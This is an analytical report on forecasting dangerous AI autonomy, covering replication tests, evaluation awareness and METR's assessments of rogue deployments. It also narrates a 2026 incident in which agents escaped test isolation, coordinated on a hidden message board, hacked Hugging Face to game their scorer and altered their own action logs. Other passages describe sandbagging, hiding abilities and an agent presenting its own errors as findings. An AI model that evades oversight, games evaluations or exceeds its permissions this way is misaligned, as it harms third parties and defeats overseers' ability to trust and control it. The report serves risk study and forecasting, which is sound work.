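Developers have largely removed replication from these frameworks. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic first treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024, and removed it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it from the abilities it tracks to a research category, so it no longer delays a release. By the time Palisade measured an 81% success rate, neither company considered the ability to replicate sufficient reason to delay a release.

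One defence of this choice is that a model capable of dangerous replication should cross a cyber threshold first. In Palisade's test, Opus 4 broke into the server every time, long before Claude models could reliably set up a copy. But this applies only to agents that steal their computing power. An agent that pays for servers could spread without being especially good at hacking, though it would need the skills that RepliBench was designed to measure.

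### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a search of more than 2,700 transcripts from the institute's earlier tests. The search found no model reasoning openly about doing badly on purpose, though in a few cases a model identified the evaluation and acted differently. Models can hide an ability when instructed to, and in the institute's experiments with small models, monitors that read what a model writes became less accurate at catching this as tasks got harder. The search covered only models released by late 2025 and could not detect intentions that the models never wrote down.

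Deliberate underperformance can make a model look less capable than it is, but not more capable. The 23 wins on Zero Energy are therefore stronger evidence of what Astra can do under those conditions than Sol's failures are of what Sol cannot do. Some failed attempts might also have succeeded with a larger budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. On The Last Ones, Mythos was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

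For unauthorised action, recognising a test could skew the result in the other direction, because a model that realises a network is fake may attack it more freely than it would attack a real company. It may also refuse a test it could pass, as GPT-5.4 did in 46 of Palisade's 82 runs. In Booz Allen's tests, one model declined a task because it had no login details, while a version of the same model tuned for cyber work carried it out.

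Tests in which a model is told to copy itself or carry out an attack cannot measure how often it would do so without being told. The best RepliBench scores rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but the institute found no evidence in that period of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

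## Reports from real work, company assessments and incidents

Direct tests measure whether a model can do a dangerous job when a tester sets the goal and supplies everything it needs. Real work is less controlled and gives models opportunities to do things nobody asked for. Reports from real use are therefore the best evidence on whether models with high scores work reliably, and on how often models exceed their permissions without a tester prompting them to.

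### Work that has to meet an employer's standard

Epoch AI gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. In October the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the grading criteria on average, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over. In November Hong reported that none of six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard for employees.

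A model that meets 65% of the criteria is further from replacing an employee than it seems, because one serious fault can make a piece of work unusable. Suppose a task has ten criteria and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. At 65% it would meet all ten about 1% of the time, at 90% about 35%, and at 97% about 74%. The share of acceptable work would stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly. A forecaster who counted only tasks that met every criterion would get little warning of that rise, so the average share of criteria met is the better leading indicator here.

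Some of the faults matter for AI research. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment. The researchers had dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the average on the remaining ones will understate progress.

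Epoch AI's trial and METR's judgment tasks, on which models fell short of people, are good evidence of a gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks. It is harder to establish whether the gap is growing. Models improved at both software tasks and designing evaluations over the past year, but METR measures software tasks in hours and describes the quality of AI-designed evaluations in words, so the two improvements can't be compared directly.

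The gap is a reason to expect fully automated AI research to arrive later, but it is much less reassuring about hacking, where success is easy to check.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI research contains both kinds of task, so a model can speed it up a lot without being able to do all of it. Benchmark scores have been a poor guide to the size of that speed-up. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) cite METR's earlier finding that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower between February and June 2025. Models already did well on coding benchmarks, so a forecaster relying on those scores would have wrongly predicted a speed-up.

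METR began a second experiment that August, but its results became unreliable. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and those who stayed were probably the ones AI helped least. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time spent on any one task.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of a newer design that doesn't ask anyone to give up AI. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot used only one task, with a result that a computer can time, and models are strongest at that kind of work. The speed-up also compares two models,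 so it doesn't measure how much either helps compared with working alone.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the broadest estimate, covering a whole company. It draws on unusual access to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Lorica (2026) summarises the work in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. A small team spent 11 weeks examining performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace.

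The team tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it. If the pace doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times its old pace without that help. But the estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

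Another weakness of the estimate as a measure of research progress is that it relies mostly on tasks with clear answers. A company that got better at training models for such tasks would appear to be speeding up even if its models' judgment improved no faster than before. Even a true doubling would be well below the sustained fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI research. Still, the team found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

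The October edition of *The Epoch Brief* reports that, on Epoch AI's new benchmark, InnovationEval, leading models could not yet automate AI research. This is compatible with METR's estimate, because people at Anthropic can still supply the judgment that the models lack.

Companies can overlook the middle stage, in which AI greatly accelerates research but doesn't yet fully automate it. In May, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's earlier risk assessment had missed this possibility. It also found that the assessment's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. Depth scores on checkable work are a reasonable warning that research will speed up. Forecasting when research will no longer need people would require tracking AI's weaker skills, such as designing an experiment and noticing when it has failed.

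### Agents inside four companies

AI companies use their newest models internally before anyone else can, so an agent running outside human control might first appear inside one of these companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses this risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their written reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored the models.

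METR asked whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Means are the harmful actions an agent could take, motive is whether it might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards. METR concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small deployment, but lacked the means to keep one running against a serious effort to find it and shut it down.

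METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and modelling adversaries. METR based these findings on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, and reports of how the companies used agents.

These weaknesses explain most of the difference between starting a deployment and sustaining one. Starting one is largely an engineering job, in which an agent gets access to a machine, launches a program and checks that it runs. To sustain it, the agent would have to anticipate a security team's next move, and would learn that it had guessed wrong only when the team shut it down. It could not practice without risking the deployment. In the chain model, strategic judgment is the weak step, and another doubling of the software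 time horizon would do little to strengthen it.

Existing scores measure persistence badly. The AI Security Institute's Zero Energy network had no security team, so a model could succeed in every run without facing a defender who responded. A benchmark with active defenders would be more informative about persistence than longer coding tasks.

METR did find evidence of a limited motive. Agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them, or to appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken an egregious action to gain long-term power. An agent that oversteps to finish a task may have no reason to keep running after the task ends.

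The companies took part voluntarily, and any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information. METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relationships influenced these decisions. It stands by its conclusions. It expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

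Anthropic published its own assessment in August. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes the 186-page report, which covers misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", though it noted that the evidence could still support "very low".

METR's conclusion about lasting deployments depended on what agents could not yet do, so the risk will rise as agents gain those abilities, even if their inclinations stay the same. Forecasters need to track those abilities directly, because a general index could rise by ten points from gains in mathematics and coding while strategic judgment barely improved, or the reverse.

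### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious known case of unauthorised action by AI agents happened in July 2026, during OpenAI's tests of its models' hacking ability. The tests ran with some safeguards off, on machines that OpenAI had tried to isolate from the internet. A technical report OpenAI published in August traces the problem back to May, and much of the problem involved an internal store of software packages that agents could download.

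| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training, given a task it could not complete offline, tried to reach the internet through the software store and failed |
| By 26 May | Other agents had succeeded, with the help of notes that agents left for each other |
| 26 June | Agents in a hacking test took administrator control of the store |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert led staff to the test, and they let it continue |
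| 4–6 July | Agent activity made the store unavailable, and OpenAI took it offline and tightened its security |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumed the tests, and agents found another way out |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity, linked it to the break-in and disclosed it |

An internal research model carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents gained administrator access to one Hugging Face computer cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion.

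Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), investigators from outside OpenAI, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get credit for tasks they couldn't do. OpenAI had written in July that the models were after test solutions. Some agents also experimented with altering the records of their own actions.

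Many of those tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that were allowed to work longer were also more likely to join the board.

Training had encouraged this behaviour. Some agents had earned rewards by probing off-limits parts of their environment, and such probing became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the internal model. This makes time horizons harder to use as a warning. A model needs persistence to finish a week-long task, but if it can't finish honestly, that persistence also gives it more time to look for a way to cheat.

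The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase joined it anyway, often to help the others. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) describes agents that risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something.

Testing one agent at a time would miss this effect. Suppose only one agent in 10,000 would set up such a board on its own. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the chance that at least one in a group of 20,000 would do so is 86%. If most of the agents that found the board then joined, a tendency too rare to show up in a few hundred separate runs could still lead to an attack by hundreds of agents.

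The incident is strong evidence of ability, because Hugging Face's systems were real and its defenders were active. OpenAI drew a similar conclusion. It wrote that the AI Security Institute's tests had shown Sol sustaining long attacks, and that such abilities apply in the real world. Sol later failed every run on the institute's Zero Energy network, where it worked without the internal model. A low score for a single agent is therefore weak evidence about what hundreds of cooperating agents can do, especially when a stronger model leads them.

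The incident is much weaker evidence that agents could survive outside human control. OpenAI had started these agents itself, and activity fell sharply as their runs ended, partly because the attack had not produced what they needed to fool the scorer. They didn't show that they could keep themselves running, and most weren't trying to. Cotra still expected leading agents to be capable of a covert, lasting deployment inside an AI company within about six months of August 2026.

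The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information from their report, though they did receive more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, so OpenAI's own report is the main source for the warning signs in May and June.

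Those signs were the best early warning of the break-in. Agents had tried to get around the same kind of restriction two months before it and had taken over an internal system two weeks before it. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. No public benchmark gave a warning this specific, but a forecaster outside the company could not have seen these signals.

### Ability and inclination

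The incident led OpenAI to build the test in which Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra is better at hacking than Sol, so the drop can't be due to a loss of skill.

OpenAI also compared models from two companies on computer tasks it chose because they tempt models to misbehave. The table shows those results alongside results from ExploitGym, the hacking test that was running when the agents attacked Hugging Face.

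| Model | Success at hacking tasks (ExploitGym) | Unsafe outcomes in computer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | 2.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30.4% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 22.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 28.4% | 18.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 11.5% |

Sol and Fable 5.1 were equally good at hacking, but Sol caused unsafe outcomes more than twice as often. Opus 5, which was the worst at hacking, had a rate of unsafe outcomes in the middle of the range. General indices would not have predicted these rates any better. Lee put Astra, Fable 5.1 and Sol within four points on the ECI, yet their rates of unsafe outcomes differ by a factor of nine.

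OpenAI designed and ran both safety tests, so the results call for caution. If it chose computer tasks on which its earlier models had misbehaved, Sol's rate would be too high relative to the others. When OpenAI prepared Astra for release, it also knew exactly what had gone wrong in July, so Astra may do better in similar situations than when it has unfamiliar opportunities to misbehave. The true rate could also be above a measured 0%, by an amount that depends on the number of runs. No violations in 300 runs would be compatible with a true rate of about 1%, which would mean 200 violations among 20,000 agents.

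Inclination also depends on how people deploy a model. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack outside systems during hacking tests could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and harness of its commercial products. At that ratio, a rate of 48% would drop below 0.5%. The July attack began in a research test, where a model could be dangerous even if the same weights were fairly safe in a product. A forecast of unauthorised action therefore has to specify the harness and instructions as well as the model.

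An index of ability can still help estimate how bad a violation would be. A weak model that ignores its restrictions may delete some files, while one as capable as Astra could break into another company. Testers have to measure violations directly to forecast how often they happen, using impossible tasks and many agents working at once.

### A flat count of cyber incidents

Hacking scores rose in 2026, but Epoch AI reported in the October edition of *The Epoch Brief* that the number of cyber incidents had stayed flat since the release of Claude Fable 5. This suggests that hacking ability does not quickly translate into harm. A forecaster who expected each jump in ability to bring a jump in attacks would have raised a false alarm.

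The lack of an increase has several possible explanations. Companies restrict what their public models will do, defenders also use AI to find flaws, and criminals may take time to change methods that already work. Victims may also discover or report break-ins months later, so the count for recent months may be incomplete.

The total is also a poor measure of autonomous attacks because it includes attacks that people carry out without AI. If autonomous agents caused 1% of incidents and their attacks increased tenfold, the total would rise by only 9%, which normal variation could hide. The flat count is good evidence against a sudden, large increase in attacks overall, but it can't rule out fast growth in autonomous attacks from a low base.

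A separate count of agents' unauthorised actions would be more useful. METR has begun to collect such incidents and grade them by how far the agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended. Its cases come from public documents, private reports by companies, and cheating in METR's own tests. Forecasters can't calculate a rate from these cases without knowing how many agents were running and how many incidents went unreported. The companies hold most of that information.

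## Dated forecasts checked against what happened

Forecasts that gave a measure, a value and a date in advance are harder to reinterpret than rising scores, almost any of which can look like a warning once an event has happened. By December 2026, several such forecasts had reached their dates or were close to them.

### Agent scores predicted from general ability

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., February 2025) predicted how AI agents would score on three benchmarks in January 2026. SWE-bench Verified tests whether agents can repair real software projects, and Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles. RE-Bench has seven AI engineering problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a strong reference solution gets 1.

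The forecast had two steps. The first was to draw a straight line through the leading models' Elo ratings and extend it to 2026. The website Chatbot Arena calculates these ratings from people's choices between two models' answers. The second step was to fit an S-shaped curve from Elo to each benchmark and read off the score at the projected rating. Elo serves here as a rough measure of general ability, so the forecast tested whether a broad measure can predict skill at particular jobs.

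When tested on 38 older models, the method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points for leading models, compared with 12.5 for extrapolating from release date alone. An index built from several benchmarks did slightly better than Elo, with an error of 8.2 points. But some of these tests covered only two months, while the real forecast covered almost a year.

Pimpale and colleagues made one set of forecasts for a simple harness and another for the best publicly known one.

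| Benchmark | Forecast, simple harness | Forecast, best harness | Best result by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | About 81% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None made | Above 1 |

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 Cybench puzzles it was given. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence, reports that the leading models had passed the reference solution on RE-Bench. Pimpale and colleagues had expected that to happen around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

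The forecasts were somewhat too high for ordinary software repair and much too low for hacking and AI research, which matter more for autonomy-related risk. Part of the reason is that the forecasters fitted their lines mostly to models from before the spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They warned that this might make their forecasts too low. Epoch AI later found that the leading ECI score rose by 6 points a year among the older kind of model and by 14 a year among reasoning models. But underestimating general progress alone would have made all three forecasts too low, so the assumed link between general ability and each benchmark must also have been wrong.

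How accurate a forecast looks also depends on where people look up the result. In spring 2026, TakeOverBench, a website that matches benchmarks to dangerous abilities, still listed a six-month-old score of 55% from a weaker model as the best Cybench result. That score would make the simple-harness forecast exactly right. The site's newest result on RepliBench, the self-replication test, was 13 months old.

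### A time-horizon forecast and its correction

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The record then was Opus 4.5's 4 hours and 49 minutes. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, and at that rate the record would have reached somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra's forecast was higher because progress might have sped up.

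The forecast was out of date in less than two months. After Opus 4.6's time horizon was measured at about 12 hours in February, Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that agents would probably reach time horizons of more than 100 hours by December. Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours.

GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours is the longest in METR's November results. The original forecast of 24 hours missed it by 0.7 doublings and the corrected forecast by 1.3. However, Astra came out in early September. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the best model at the end of December would have a horizon of about 85 hours, and the corrected forecast would be much closer than the original. METR also changed its tasks between the forecasts and the result, so neither forecast was for quite the same measure as the result.

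Cotra expects task length to become a worse measure of difficulty as tasks get longer, because several people can the more easily share a month-long project than the debugging of one failed test. If some agents can finish 80-hour pieces of a project while others divide up the work and keep records, the measured horizon could suddenly become much longer. A forecaster at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has already run into a version of this problem. Redwood's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the horizon on easily checked software tasks at around 20 times METR's figure. The forecaster had expected about 4 times, and that error alone amounts to 2.3 doublings.

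Cotra forecast that the ECI would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by November, so the index rose about 20 points instead of 15. Epoch AI's change of method accounts for perhaps one of those points.

These errors don't have a consistent direction. In December 2024, Cotra made similar forecasts for 2025 and overestimated results on nearly every benchmark. Lowering the 2026 forecasts to correct for that would have made them less accurate.

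### From time horizons to automated coding

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In its first model, the project calculated the date from METR's time horizons. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved project leader Daniel Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of METR's new tasks and newly measured models.

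Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The forecast dates also depend heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing this one assumption could move the project's date from 2028 to 2049.

By August the project had largely replaced the time horizon with "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. In its simplest form, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) assumes that the uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

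months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates are an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of 5 months. These put the Automated Coder 21 months away, in about May 2028. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift at 4, and their answers over time imply a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Those values move the date to June 2027. A current uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, moves it to spring 2030.

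Coding uplift is more directly related to the forecast event than a time horizon is, because it describes what happens at work and the value needed for that event is less uncertain. But uplift is much harder to measure. METR's second experiment on developers' speed became unreliable, and Anthropic's figure is its employees' own guess.

This forecast hasn't come due, so people can check only the path towards it. The project compares events with *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in April 2025, and estimates that they are moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The estimate depends on which predictions are included, and the project dropped some older ones about benchmarks and computing power from its August comparison. It now says its dates assume companies go as fast as technically possible, so a missed date won't count against the model if governments slow AI down.

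### Forecasts defined by breadth

In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance that "Minimal AGI" would exist before 2028, the news site Digg reported. Legg uses the term for an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. A system far better than any person at mathematics and hacking would not qualify unless it could also do the ordinary tasks.

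Nobody can score this forecast until the event happens or 2028 begins, and even then it will provide only one result. A common penalty is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Legg's penalty would be 0.12 if Minimal AGI arrives in time and 0.42 if it doesn't, while someone who said 50% would get 0.25 either way. People may also disagree about whether Minimal AGI has arrived, a problem that rarely arises with a time horizon.

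Anthropic has forecast "powerful AI", its term for systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives this a chance of around 6%. It credits Anthropic for making a prediction, but says a more precise definition and intermediate predictions would have been better. Without those, observers learn almost nothing from the forecast until the deadline.

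Cotra's January forecasts include a more useful measure of breadth, with two tasks in each of five fields. Cotra gave one task in each pair about an 80% chance of being done by AI in 2026, and the other about 20%. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored these forecasts in mid-August.

| Field | Task given 80% | Task given 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Hardest Olympiad problem: done | Publishable paper: done in spirit |
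| Playing games | Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | *Slay the Spire 2* like a top player: not done |
| Making games | Simple two-hour story game: probably done | Very good ten-hour game: not done |
| Video | Coherent four-minute film: close | Film of festival quality: not done |
| Logistics | Child's birthday party: unclear | Wedding for 100 guests: far from done |

Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected overall, with mathematics well ahead and logistics and video roughly on schedule. A forecaster who checked only mathematics would have concluded that everything was running early. Organising a wedding is also closer than solving an Olympiad problem to what an agent outside human control would have to do, because it involves months of dealing with strangers and money, and many mistakes are hard to undo. The ten tasks may still overstate breadth,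 because Cotra chose them partly for being easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

In the same post, Cotra put the odds by the end of 2026 at 10% for full automation of AI research, 5% for an AI better than the top human expert in every field, and 0.5% for a permanent loss of control. None of these had happened by early December, but the odds were so low that this hardly tests the forecasts.

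Before launching ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, ARC Prize made an informal forecast about adaptability: people would continue to need fewer actions than AI, even in games that AI could finish. The forecast proved wrong less than six months after the launch, when Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on nearly every level.

### The models of 2026 and what they did

None of these forecasters predicted when an autonomous attack would happen. We can put the year's scores next to the events to see whether their measures could have predicted the date. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are from the standard harness. ECI scores up to July come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September, and the two later scores use its November scale. A dash marks a missing figure.

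| Model | Released in 2026 | ECI | Time horizon | ARC-AGI-3 | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 155.0 | About 12 hours | 0.5% | Set up a working copy of another model in 81% of runs |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | – | Too long to measure reliably | – | First to finish the first network attack |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 155.9 | – | 0.18% | None known |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 158.7 | – | 0.43% | Finished the first network attack |
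| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | – | – | – | Unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 test runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 161.1 | Depends on how testers count cheating | 7.8% | Took part in the Hugging Face break-in, failed on Zero Energy |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 | – | 30.2% | None known |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 169 | About 40 hours | 62.7% | Beat Zero Energy |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | – | – | 70.3% | Beat Zero Energy |
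| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | – | 81.2% | Not tested on Zero Energy |

Only Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra have usable values on all three measures, and they came out seven months apart. Neither Mythos model has an ECI or ARC-AGI-3 score here, though one was the first to finish a network attack and the other took the most unsanctioned actions in the AI Security Institute's July runs. OpenAI's internal prototype, which carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in, doesn't appear at all. Companies restrict access to the models they consider most dangerous, so outsiders often can't test the models for which warnings matter most.

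Release date also confounds the comparison, because every ECI score in the table is higher than the one before it, and so is every ARC-AGI-3 score if the three below 1% are excluded. Any event late in the year will therefore seem to follow from a high score on both.

The first network attack is the clearest evidence against using ARC-AGI-3 as a warning of dangerous autonomy. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both completed the attack in April, when no leading model had scored even 1% on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games. Evidently, a model didn't need the adaptability those games test to take over a small, undefended network where it already had a foothold.

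The time horizon did better, giving useful notice of the date, though it overestimated Opus 4.6. The attack would take human experts about 20 hours. METR published a 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 on 20 February, about two months before the news about Mythos. On METR's curve, with its usual slope, a model with that horizon should finish a 20-hour task 39% of the time. But Opus 4.6 didn't finish the attack in any of ten attempts, which would happen less than 1% of the time if 39% were right.

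GPT-6 Astra's success on Zero Energy can't settle which measure is better, because Astra improved in many areas at once. At launch, OpenAI reported that the model had saturated FrontierMath's top tier, ARC-AGI-3 and ExploitBench. Someone tracking progress in mathematics and someone tracking progress on unfamiliar games could both claim to have predicted the Zero Energy result.

Success on Irregular's tests of real systems rose from Sol to Astra, from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any elite challenges. The largest gain was on the easy challenges, as you would expect if Astra mainly became more reliable at ordinary steps. That fits the view that breadth within hacking matters for long attacks, though it is only one comparison.

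### Models released close together

Comparing two models can show whether breadth or depth better predicts dangerous autonomy only if the models date from about the same time, the two measures rank them differently, and both have taken the same test of a dangerous ability. There are four candidate pairs from 2026, but none meets all three conditions.

**Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4** came out 28 days apart. GPT-5.4 had the higher ECI, at 156.5 against 155.0, but the AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.6 got further into the first network. Opus 4.6 also had the top ARC-AGI-3 score when that test launched, at 0.5%. This is slight evidence that adaptability is a better predictor than the general index, but the two ECI ranges overlap and a score as low as 0.5% gives almost no information.

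**Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5**, both from April, were level on the AI Security Institute's expert puzzles. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics pointed to similar results on a range of hacking benchmarks. In May the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the first network in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It was also the first model to finish a second network, Cooling Tower. The gap between 6 and 3 could easily be due to chance. Even if it is real, the comparison can't help us choose between ECI and ARC-AGI-3, because Mythos has no score on either.

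**Sol and Opus 5** are the best pair to compare. They came out 15 days apart with almost the same ECI. Opus 5 scored nearly four times as high on ARC-AGI-3, which measures adaptability, but Sol did clearly better on ExploitGym, which tests hacking. Taken at face value, the ARC-AGI-3 scores put the two models in the wrong order for hacking ability. However, the standard harness lowered Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score, and with its memory restored Sol might have matched or beaten Opus 5 on that test. OpenAI also reported the ExploitGym results, and it may have been better at getting good performance out of Sol, its own model.

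**GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1** probably came out within a few weeks of each other. Fable 5.1 led on the software version of the ECI, Astra led in mathematics, and they tied on Artificial Analysis's general index. Astra did much better on ExploitGym, so a forecaster relying on software skill would have picked the wrong model. This is some evidence against the view that software depth is the natural guide to hacking ability. There is no ARC-AGI-3 comparison of the two models under the standard harness.

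Of the four pairs of models, one weakly supports adaptability as a predictor, one weakly counts against it, one counts against software depth, and one gives no evidence either way. No pair has all three of a time horizon for both models, an undisputed ARC-AGI-3 ranking and a shared end-to-end attack test. Even with complete data, four pairs would be too few, because a measure with no predictive value would rank all four correctly by chance one time in sixteen.

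### Lead time, misses, false alarms and ranking

Three events are dated clearly enough to apply the criteria for a leading indicator: the first network attack in April, the Hugging Face break-in in July, and the Zero Energy results in December. Lead times here are measured from the date a score was published.

| Measure | April | July | December | False alarms | Ranking at the same date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
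| ECI | No unusual rise | No unusual rise | No unusual rise | Four new records from January to August | One pair wrong, one tied, one right |
| Time horizon | Two to four months | No agreed value | Under two weeks | Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Untested |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Missed | Missed | Three months | Possibly Opus 5 | One pair right, one wrong |

The ECI stayed close to its trend throughout. GPT-5.4 Pro, the record holder in March, was within half a point of the trend line just before the first network was compromised, and Astra's launch score of 166 was less than a point above the line. Sol failed on Zero Energy and Astra succeeded, but the move from Sol to Astra looks like ordinary progress on the ECI. A rule that treated every new record as a warning would have missed little, but it would have produced a warning every couple of months.

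The time horizon's four-month figure depends on a generous threshold. It counts Opus 4.5, whose horizon implied a 23% chance of finishing a 20-hour attack, though the model never finished one. The measure was unusable for most of the following year. From May, METR's tasks were too short to measure the best models, and METR published its figure for Astra 11 weeks after the model's release.

ARC-AGI-3 has the opposite record. Its scores gave no warning in April or July, then jumped sharply three months before the hardest network result. The July miss was partly due to the harness. OpenAI's warning of 7 August, based on direct tests of hacking, came before Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score and concerned the right ability.

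A forecaster who ignored every benchmark and distrusted the newest leading models would have done as well as one who used any of these measures. Improving on that requires filling in the missing results. The cheapest useful experiment would be to run Opus 5 on Zero Energy under the same conditions as Sol. The two models have nearly the same ECI and were released two weeks apart, so if Opus 5 clearly did better, that would be the first good evidence that skill at unfamiliar games predicts a successful attack better than general ability does. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run, a dozen runs would cost about $2,000.
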